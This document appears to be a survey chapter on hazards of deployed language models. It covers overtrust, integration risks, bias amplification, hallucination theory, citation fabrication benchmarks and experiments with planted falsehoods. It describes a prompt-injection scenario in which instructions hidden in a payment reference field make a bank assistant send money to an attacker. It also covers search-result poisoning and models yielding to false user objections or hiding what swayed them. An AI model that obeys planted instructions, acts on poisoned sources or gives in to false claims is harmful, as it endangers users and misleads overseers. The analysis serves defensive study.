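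Users may mistake the model for an expert, which is a hazard however accurate the model is. Gipiškis and colleagues write that people who lack confidence or are in distress may be especially likely to trust a system too much. Helsedirektoratet adds that health workers may accept an answer more readily when it agrees with what they already expected. If so, the tool is least likely to help when their first guess is wrong, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable. Product makers can interrupt the conversation with a notice that directs users to a reliable source, as some have done for questions about elections. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using such notices only for subjects where the benefit outweighs the distraction.

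### Integration

Less research covers what happens after a model is built into other software and workplaces. About 60% of the papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed dealt with problems in the model's direct output, and only about 25% dealt with harm in particular fields such as health or education, with some papers in both groups. Several of the examples below are therefore scenarios rather than recorded incidents.

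When a product reads emails, web pages or other documents, the model receives them as text, just as it receives its instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. David C imagined a bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their spending. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field, and when the assistant later reads the transactions, it follows the instructions and sends the attacker money. In 2023 he saw no certain remedy, and in 2026 *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* still treated separating instructions from data as an open problem. Product makers can limit the damage by ensuring that nothing in a document can authorise an action.

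Ordinary mistakes can spread in a similar way if software acts on the model's output without a check. Helsedirektoratet reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is concerned that a device that summarises conversations between patients and staff could add a diagnosis nobody discussed. A doctor who reads the summary might notice the error, but if the device writes directly into the diagnosis field of the patient's record, a billing program or prescription checker may use the invented diagnosis first. The survey recommends that a model only propose actions such as database changes, and that conventional software with fixed rules decide whether to carry them out. Such rules can reject a diagnosis code that does not exist, but they will accept a real code for the wrong disease.

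Systems often have more permissions than they need. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a product that can connect freely to the internet to look things up may also be able to send emails or order goods. They recommend "least privilege", under which the operator permits a short list of actions and blocks everything else. David C suggested that product makers ask whether they could accept the worst thing the application has permission to do. The hospital's summariser needs to read one patient's notes and write one summary, so it should not be able to open another patient's file. Limiting permissions protects against both attackers and mistakes, even if the model never improves.

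Relying on a single company is risky because the company may raise prices, withdraw the model or fail. Shared faults are a less obvious risk. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that products built on a few models may all make the same mistakes and may reject or misjudge the same people. Suppose a summariser misses an allergy in one out of 1,000 sets of notes, and a patient visits two hospitals. If the hospitals use unrelated models whose errors are independent, the chance that both miss the allergy is one in a million. If they use the same model and the notes are similar, the chance could be close to one in 1,000, since whatever caused the error at the first hospital will probably cause it at the second. A hospital can keep a fallback that does not use the model, but only a regulator or a large buyer is likely to notice that a whole region relies on the same model.

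Staff may lose skills that they no longer use. According to Helsedirektoratet, health workers may become less able to challenge a wrong suggestion and may struggle to do the work themselves during a network failure. It also worries that students who train with AI tools from the start may never acquire the skills. It cites warnings from the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service, as well as an international survey in which many health workers expressed concern. The survey measures people's fears, and Helsedirektoratet acknowledges that experience may change this assessment. Hospitals could have staff write some summaries by hand, but this would take up part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

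Responsibility becomes unclear when several parties contribute to one mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe software that checks the claims in an answer against a trusted source and sends the answer to a reviewer if too few are supported. In their example the threshold is 85%, so an answer with three supported claims out of four (75%) goes to the reviewer. Under the same rule, a summary with nine supported claims out of ten would pass, even if the tenth was an invented allergy. The developer's model invented the allergy, the supplier may have chosen the threshold, the hospital accepted the product, and a doctor relied on the summary, so each party can blame another.

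Chaturvedi and colleagues want a named person or organisation to be accountable for each of these decisions, with the reasons recorded. The law may not settle who is responsible after an accident. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in February 2025 because member states could not agree. Helsedirektoratet still holds managers responsible for proper introduction and training, so a Norwegian hospital has definite duties before any accident.

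### How a biased training set changes form

Chen and colleagues write that harms from different stages "layer rather than replace one another". For example, a biased training set becomes a different problem for a different person at each stage.

Cui and colleagues note that "he" is more common than "she" in training text, so models learn less about the contexts in which "she" appears and write "he" more readily. Suppose that 70% of the sentences about doctors in the training text use "he" and 30% use "she", and that the model learns these proportions exactly. If the software draws words at random in these proportions, about 70% of the doctors it writes about will be men. If it always picks the most likely word, they will all be men. The output is then more biased than the data, even though the model learned the data perfectly. Gipiškis and colleagues call this bias amplification.

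Deployment exposes users to the bias. For example, someone who asks a public chatbot for ten short stories about doctors may find that every doctor is a man. Gipiškis and colleagues cite evidence that people who have worked with a biased model can continue to make similarly biased decisions after they stop using it, so correcting the model would not undo that effect.

Integration can turn a bias in wording into a difference in treatment. Suppose the hospital's summariser leaves out severe pain for 2% of the patients who have it, but for 6% of those whose notes quote them speaking a dialect that is rare in the training text. Among 1,000 patients with severe pain in each group, that is 20 omissions in the first group and 60 in the second. If a doctor reads the original notes and catches half of the omissions, 10 and 30 remain. If a scheduling program sorts patients by their summaries and nobody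 reads the notes, all 80 patients may wait longer than they should. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but without the doctor the gap between the groups grows from 20 patients to 40.

According to Helsedirektoratet, bias can also be unlawful discrimination if it affects someone's right to benefits or access to health services. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems of this kind to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Helsedirektoratet suggests that a hospital could offer an affected group of patients an alternative without AI. This would help those patients but leave the model unchanged.

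The bias can also return to the training data. If the faulty summaries enter the medical record and a developer later trains a model on it, the new model will learn that speakers of the dialect seldom report severe pain. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* warns that errors can reinforce themselves in this way when text written by models enters training data without a label. To detect the problem, the developer could count words or dialects in the training text, an outside tester could give the model pairs of notes that differ only in dialect, and the hospital could compare waiting times.

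### Which hazards already presuppose a system

The survey divides what surrounds a deployed model into five elements: the way the software assembles the model's input, the data the model can reach, its tools, its authority to act, and the people who supervise it. As a rough test, a hazard in the inventory presupposes a system if describing it requires mentioning at least one of these elements.

None of the development hazards depend on a particular product. An assessor with access to the training data and the weights could look for private text, memorised passages, signs of tampering and poor calibration before any product existed. The labour and environmental harms of training have already occurred by then. The assessor could not tell whether anyone would ever ask a question that leads the model to reveal a person's address.

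Only some of the deployment hazards can be assessed without knowing how the model will be used. An assessor can test for uneven performance and out-of-date knowledge with just the model, a set of questions and today's date. Misuse is partly testable. An assessor can check whether the model will write a fraudulent email, but the number of fraudsters who try depends on who has access and what alternatives they have. A silent update is a hazard only if someone relies on the old behaviour. Excessive trust can arise only when the model has users, and it probably varies with what the product looks like and how its makers describe it.

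Every integration hazard presupposes a system, but some involve a weakness in the model itself. For example, an assessor can give a model documents with planted instructions and count how often it follows them. This test measures the model's weakness, but the danger depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that can only write text might embarrass its owner, while a bank's assistant that can make payments could empty an account. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly distinguish inherent capabilities, which a model has on its own, from extrinsic ones, which it gains from tools. Writing a payment instruction is an inherent capability, while sending it is extrinsic because it requires a tool.

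Dependence on one model is an unusual hazard because it involves many systems at once. If one assessor studied only the hospital's summariser and another studied only the next hospital's, each could find the system safe and well run without noticing that both would fail on the same patient. Someone who assesses the model itself is better placed to ask about shared failures, if the developer is willing to say how many hospitals use it.

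## When the model is the source: theory and tests of the model alone

Falsehoods that originate with the model are among the easiest hazards to study without a product, because an assessor needs only the model, some questions and a reliable set of answers. Researchers have also tried to prove that language models must produce such falsehoods. The proofs work best for models that have completed only the first stage of training, and they explain less about the models people use.

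### Likely text and true text

Training text contains novels, jokes and lies as well as facts, and a model that imitates all of it will give some probability to the false parts. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that removing every falsehood from the text would not prevent this. A model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may still give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which nobody wrote and which may be false.

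A very crude model that records only which word follows which shows how this happens. In the training text, half of the sentences start with "Leila" and half with "Max", and after "a" the next word is "car" half the time and "cat" half the time. The model will write each of the four possible sentences a quarter of the time, so half of its output will be sentences that were not in the training text. A modern language model uses far more context and would easily avoid confusing the two owners. But it too has to recombine words to write anything new, and some of the new sentences will be false.

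Weidinger and colleagues gave further reasons why patterns in text are a poor guide to truth. A false statement such as "pigs fly" can be common in text. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" look almost the same, and some early models did not reliably tell such pairs apart. Whether "Obama is president" is true depends on when someone says it. They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem. These reasons explain why errors are possible, but they don't predict how many there will be or on which subjects.

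### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried to make such predictions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their main theorem concerns base models (models before fine-tuning). It extends a result from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions from users or answers such as "I don't know".

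The proof links writing valid statements to a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or not. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. The tester counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does badly on this test must also write errors:

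error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *m* is the share of statements that the model misclassifies, *V* is the number of valid answers to a question, and *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to answers above the threshold and the total probability of those answers in the training text.

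For example, suppose every question asks for the birthday of a person missing from the training data, and the kind of text the model imitates always answers such questions with a date. The model has no information about the right date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is right about the errors but wrong about all the valid statements. Valid statements make up half of the test, so *m* is 50%.

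The two valid answers are the correct date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is 2/364, or about 0.5%. No answer is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" every time, so it makes no errors. "I don't know" has a probability of 100% in the model, which is above the threshold, and 0% in the text, so *δ* is 100%. The lower bound then falls below zero, so the theorem allows a model with no errors. Kalai and colleagues accordingly write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a program that avoids them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

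Base models don't behave like this because the first stage of training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the words that come next. If the text contains a date, a model that put all its probability on "I don't know" would incur a large penalty. Training therefore pushes *δ* towards zero. Calibration here means matching the text, which is different from matching confidence to accuracy. A finished model's confidence could match its accuracy while *δ* remained large, because the model declines questions that the text would have answered.

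### Facts that appear once

Some birthdays are in the training data and some are not. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a collection are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people who are not in the collection. The model can only guess those birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions.

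The theorem itself is a little weaker because it subtracts three terms: *δ*, a small term for lucky guesses, and a term that shrinks as the training data grow. With 100 million birthday statements and *δ* at zero, the other two terms total about 2 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million statements that minimum is less than 8%, and with ten thousand the theorem guarantees nothing.

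The theorem uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, so a model could memorise every birthday it saw and still have the predicted error rate. ScienceAlert told its readers that a model is more likely to hallucinate about a fact the less often it sees that fact in training, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so nothing else in the data helps to predict them, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about the same people as the training text covers, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues expect that dropping some assumptions, such as the single wording and the error-free data, would raise the error rate. A mismatch between the questions and the training text can raise or lower it. If a chatbot's users ask mostly about celebrities, it will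 make fewer errors than the theorem predicts, and if they ask about their neighbours, it will make more.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained word-pair models, similar to the crude one above, on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is about half that of a perfectly calibrated model. The theorem permits the difference because calibration also got worse.

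They then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced false statements by up to 40%. In language models that they fine-tuned on short biographies, the repetition helped significantly in six of eight set-ups. The results support the theory, but Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, and the experiments used artificial collections of facts that are much tidier than the web.

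### Why finished models still guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, so the theorem cannot explain why finished chatbots still invent things. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

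Most of the tests that developers compete on work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no reward for declining to answer in four other prominent tests. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, and a version that guesses will usually outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know".

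They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the instructions ask for an answer only when the model is more than 75% confident, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then loses 1.8 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. School examiners have long used similar penalties.

The group published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would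 reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty for wrong answers.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer makes the test fairer, but the models in the same experiment did not adjust their guessing nearly enough. When the question stated that a wrong answer would lose three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

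### Objections to the theory

Some critics think calibration is the wrong focus. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work within the 2023 framework and define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making statements outside its training data.

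Neither result applies to a model that repeats its training text or declines to answer, although this one sounds more pessimistic than "inevitable only for base models". The proof also makes the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. On that assumption, a model that has never seen "3 + 8 = 11" has no basis for ranking it above "3 + 8 = 12". The result therefore fits birthdays much better than arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

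*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reaches a similar position through a different argument. It treats hallucination as a by-product of generalisation, because a model applies what it learned to cases that may not fit, but accepts that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know". The two sides disagree more about whether a model that often declines to answer is still the kind of model they are discussing than about the mathematics.

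Models have often invented references to books and articles, and some of these have ended up in court filings. Kalai and colleagues' theory has a harder time explaining these errors. Authors want people to notice their work, so a typical article is listed in many places, such as personal web pages, journal sites and other articles' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, and the theory implies that models should seldom get them wrong.

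Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the 2026 version. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store publication details, just as models that read text in multi-letter chunks are poor at counting letters. The classification theorem covers errors of this kind, but this explanation does not provide the precise prediction that made the birthday example attractive, because nobody can estimate a model's rate of invented references by counting how many references appear once.

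The claim about incentives is also hard to test. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that later training rewards models for making things up. The study tested three families of open models, each saved at four stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Naboulsi registered the predictions before running any model.

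On questions about real but little-cited work, 4.8% of base models' answers contained at least one citation that was invented or did not support the claim, compared with 56.7% of fully trained models' answers. Base models seldom cite anything, so their lower rate does not show that they are more honest. One base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its fully trained version.

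Changing only the prompt gave more telling results. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a bad citation rose from 34% to 74% in models that had been through later training, but fell from 9% to less than 1% in base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length does not explain the rise. One of the registered predictions was that, if training had taught the models to invent citations for reward, the increase across training stages would be steepest for obscure work. It was not, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling this would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

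Early experiments with rewarding models for declining to answer are promising but limited. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models credit in training for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Too much credit could teach a model to decline every question. If every attempt at a question ends in "I don't know", all the attempts earn the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse.

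### References from 26 models

The theory doesn't establish how often finished models invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues measured this in a September 2026 study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers, then asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier that leads to the paper. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web.

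The researchers searched four bibliographic indexes for each title and checked possible matches by hand. They called a reference fabricated if its title matched no paper in any index. If the paper was real, they called the reference verifiable when an identifier led to the paper and a partial match when no identifier did. The models could also decline to give a reference.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches and 1.7% were refusals. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Mistral's small Ministral 3B. The five models released in 2026 did better than the group as a whole, but still fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in only 31.8%. Some of that improvement may come from training data that include more recent papers.

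Naming a real paper was easier than describing it correctly. The table shows three models that found real papers about equally often.

| Model | Verifiable references, share of all responses | Correct authors, share of verifiable references | Every detail correct, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

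When the model gave the wrong author list for a paper, the first name was usually correct and the rest were made up. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would miss this error.

The study also suggests that most of the fabricated references were new inventions rather than widely repeated errors like the drug myth discussed earlier. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers had removed was itself a published fabrication. If the models had been repeating fabrications from their training data, their answers should have resembled the published ones. They seldom did, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

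Those 50 passages could also make the test unusually hard, since there may be no real paper that fits a gap an invented one used to fill. Topaz and colleagues adjusted for differences in the mix of passages each model received, and the results hardly changed, but this does not show how the models would do on ordinary passages. They also asked the models for complete details, which people don't always do. They did not check whether a real paper supported the passage, so even a perfect reference could be the wrong one to cite.

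### What declining does to an error rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details. For every 100 requests, it answered about 48 and fabricated about 10 references, or 21.3% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests and fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore looks safer than Sonnet 4.5 per request but less safe per answer.

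The better choice depends on how much harm a fabrication does. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 produced about three fewer fabrications than Sonnet 4.5, but it can have produced at most 38 verifiable references, compared with Sonnet's 77. Sonnet 4.5 is the better choice for a researcher who checks every reference anyway. Opus 4.8 might be better for a service that prints references without checking them. The comparison is rough because the models did not all receive the same number of prompts for each passage.

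AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in many fields. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The test also has a separate "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

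When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or gave partial answers on the other 9%, which means it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

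The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few. To judge whether a model is useful as well as cautious, an assessor needs at least two figures, such as accuracy and the share of wrong answers.

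### Why there is no single rate

Topaz and colleagues concluded that "no single rate characterizes language models as a class". An average can hide how much the models differ. The average fabrication rate of the 26 models, counting each equally, was 54.7%. The best and worst models alone average almost the same, 54.3%, though neither has a rate near that figure. Adding a few more small models to the study would have raised the overall average without any change in the technology.

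Even a single model's error rate varies with the prompt and the task. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations more than doubled the share of answers containing a bad citation. A model that invents references when working from memory may do much better when it summarises a patient's notes. Results also go out of date. The best AA-Omniscience score rose within about a year, and older tests such as TruthfulQA, from 2021, are now mainly of historical interest.

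An assessor can safely list falsehoods that the model originates as a hazard of language models in general. All 26 models fabricated references, and the theory gives a sound reason to expect errors from base models on facts missing from their training data. It is less certain why finished models still guess, but developers can already address the likely reasons by training models to decline and scoring them accordingly. An error rate means little without the name of the model, the date, the questions and the share of questions that the model declined.

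## When the model passes on a falsehood it was given: controlled experiments

A language model can also be wrong because its input was wrong. To study this without a product, researchers put a known falsehood in the input and check whether the model repeats it in its answer. They then know where the falsehood came from, which outsiders can rarely establish for a product in use. But the researchers also decide how many inputs are false, so the experiments measure how a model responds to a false input, not how often it would receive one.

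### A false claim in the prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, took patient descriptions that doctors had checked and added one fabricated detail to each. A description might mention a blood test that does not exist. The researchers collected 5,400 answers from six models under three conditions: default settings, a prompt meant to keep the model from passing on the false detail, and a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word).

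With default settings, the models repeated or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 50% to 82.7% of answers. Omar and colleagues report that the preventive prompt lowered the average across models from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, which did best overall, it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

These rates combine two kinds of error. A model that recommends treatment because of the made-up test passes on a falsehood. If it also explains what the test measures, it adds a new one, and a reader who knows that the test was in the notes may mistake the explanation for medical knowledge.

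The same group then compared types of document in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, instead reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The false claims appeared in hospital discharge notes, social media posts and simulated patient cases. Each claim had a neutral version and ten versions that used a logical fallacy to support it.

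Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept a claim, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for health managers. A commentary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center adds that models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones.

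Trusting a discharge note more than a forum post is usually sensible, but it does little to protect the hospital's summariser from the errors it is most likely to receive. The wrong allergy in the earlier example comes from a nurse and appears in the proper field of an official record.

A user can also make a false claim after the model has answered correctly. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions. A simulated user stated a false claim either with the question or as an objection to the model's answer. The user posed as a doctor, nurse, medical student or layperson, and cited a fake article, fake clinical guidelines or no evidence. In half of the trials, the system prompt contained the correct answer. Ten repetitions of every combination made 1.2 million trials.

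The models gave in to 6.99% of objections but accepted 2.53% of false claims included in the question. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers only cases where the model's initial answer was correct. SycEval, an earlier test with questions from the same collection, found that models accepted false claims included in the question more often than they gave in to objections.

Objections from supposed doctors succeeded more often (9.01%) than those from laypeople (5.05%). Fake guidelines made models more likely to accept claims that came with the question (3.08%, up from 1.99%) but less likely to give in to objections (5.67%, down from 8.69%). Models that write out their reasoning before answering examined fake evidence more closely when it came as an objection, which may explain the difference. Putting the correct answer in the system prompt reduced the success rate of objections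 only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

The rate for objections ranged from 0.41% to 14.12% across the five models. The model with the lowest rate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed well with human raters' grades on a sample of 480 trials, but a separate grader would have made the comparison between models more convincing. The choice of questions affected the results more than the choice of model did, so a different set of 500 questions could have produced quite different rates.

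Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found much higher rates on 8,627 multiple-choice questions. They added one sentence to each question, either giving a fabricated clinical finding in favour of a wrong option or simply asserting that the wrong option was correct. The table shows how often each model then chose that option.

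| Model | After a fabricated finding | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The apparent source of the sentence mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when a bare assertion seemed to come from an authority than without it, but only 4 points more often when the assertion seemed to come from the patient. Ignoring all such sentences would not be a good solution, because a sentence in favour of the right option led every model to choose it more than 88% of the time.

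Readers often get no warning from the answers. GPT-5.4 left the bare assertion out of its visible answer in 87% of the cases Linzmayer and Elhadad examined for this, and in 61% of those cases it had chosen the wrong option. They also had another model try to detect when a misleading sentence had influenced a decision. It detected 78% of the influenced decisions when it had guidance and could read an open model's full reasoning, but no more than 32% when it could read only an answer. Companies usually withhold the full reasoning of their most capable models.

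Across these experiments, acceptance rates range from less than 1% to more than 80%. Some of this variation probably comes from differences between the tasks. Ping and colleagues asked directly about the disputed claim, while Omar and colleagues put the fabrication among the background details of a case, where the task did not call for checking it. Linzmayer and Elhadad's questions were also hard. The smallest model they tested answered only 47% correctly even without a misleading sentence, and a model that cannot produce the right answer has little basis for rejecting a false one.

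### False pages in search results

OWASP recommends retrieval from trusted databases as a remedy for misinformation, but a search can also return false pages. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this problem, using systems that are now obsolete. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a fake document for each of about 3,000 questions, then added the documents to large collections of Wikipedia and news text. The fakes made up at most about 0.1% of the passages, but deliberate fakes reduced the share of correct answers by 14% to 87%, depending on the search method, the model and the style of the fakes.

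So few fakes could do so much damage because GPT-3.5 had written each one for a particular question. Search software retrieves text that matches the question, so the fakes were common in the search results even though they were rare in the collection. The crudest fakes, which just restated the false answer in ten different ways, did the most harm. In one set-up, they reduced accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 41% to 15%, though such repetition would probably not convince many people.

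A misleading passage can cause errors other than the one it contains. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models a misleading passage and examined the 2,350 answers they produced when they did not decline. The models repeated the planted falsehood in 59.6% of these answers, gave some other wrong answer in 36.2%, and were correct in only 4.3%. They therefore originated more than a third of the false answers rather than relaying them from the passage.

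People often judge a page by its source, and *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models do the same. The researchers used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, and labelled each document with a matching web address. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The models could not have learned the budget in training, since the agency does not exist. The researchers instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

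The table shows how often three models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the models also received an article in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the fan fiction contains an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Give the encyclopedia's answer when the two disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
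| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the more reliable of two sources, but it also almost always treated the fan fiction as true when that was its only source. The models could correctly state which sources were more reliable, but they did not consistently act on this. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

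These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The differences between tasks are still a good reason not to rely on a single test. The SMeL Test also rewards trust in reputable sources, so a model with a perfect score could still repeat the wrong allergy from an official record.

A falsehood can mislead models more when several pages repeat it. EchoNet, a benchmark that a developer released in 2026, gives models search results in which real and fake pages disagree. Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* reports that the nine models easily spotted isolated lies, but their average accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when several fake pages around a real one repeated the same falsehood. Fake pages never fooled two of the models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8.

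Research on search agents, which run several searches before they answer, points to a likely cause. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that such agents treat paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources. Ten websites that copied one rumour provide no more evidence than the site that started it. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, each search returns only three passages, so three copies of a false claim could also push the real source out of the results.

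The researchers added copies of either a false claim or the true one to a collection of 21 million passages, varying the number of copies. The true copies matter because a model could resist false majorities by ignoring how many sources agree, but it would then gain nothing when many sources are right.

A model's instructions can greatly affect how well it copes with misleading documents. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a search agent built on GPT-5.4 got 81.7% of its tasks right with clean documents but 15.7% after the researchers added misleading ones. In a related run of 100 tasks with misleading documents, a general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Two other versions of the instructions raised it to 67 and 64. The model was the same throughout, so someone who tested it with only the original instructions would have greatly underestimated what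 it could do.

Even with better instructions, about a third of the answers were wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of seven research systems with 5,933 misleading documents. Defences before and after the research stage made the systems less likely to adopt false conclusions but did not eliminate the problem.

False information can also come from another model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied debates among models in which one model's contributions contained planted misinformation. In the main set of debates, the other models adopted the misinformation in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the task. They adopted ordinary answers from their peers more often, in 26% to 71% of cases, so they could distinguish the two to some extent.

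Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the fake documents and, in some set-ups, to answer questions using those documents. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe language models in three roles, as attacker, victim and defender. Attackers use models to write false articles, simulate public comments and fabricate evidence, and defenders use models to detect false claims and check them against sources.

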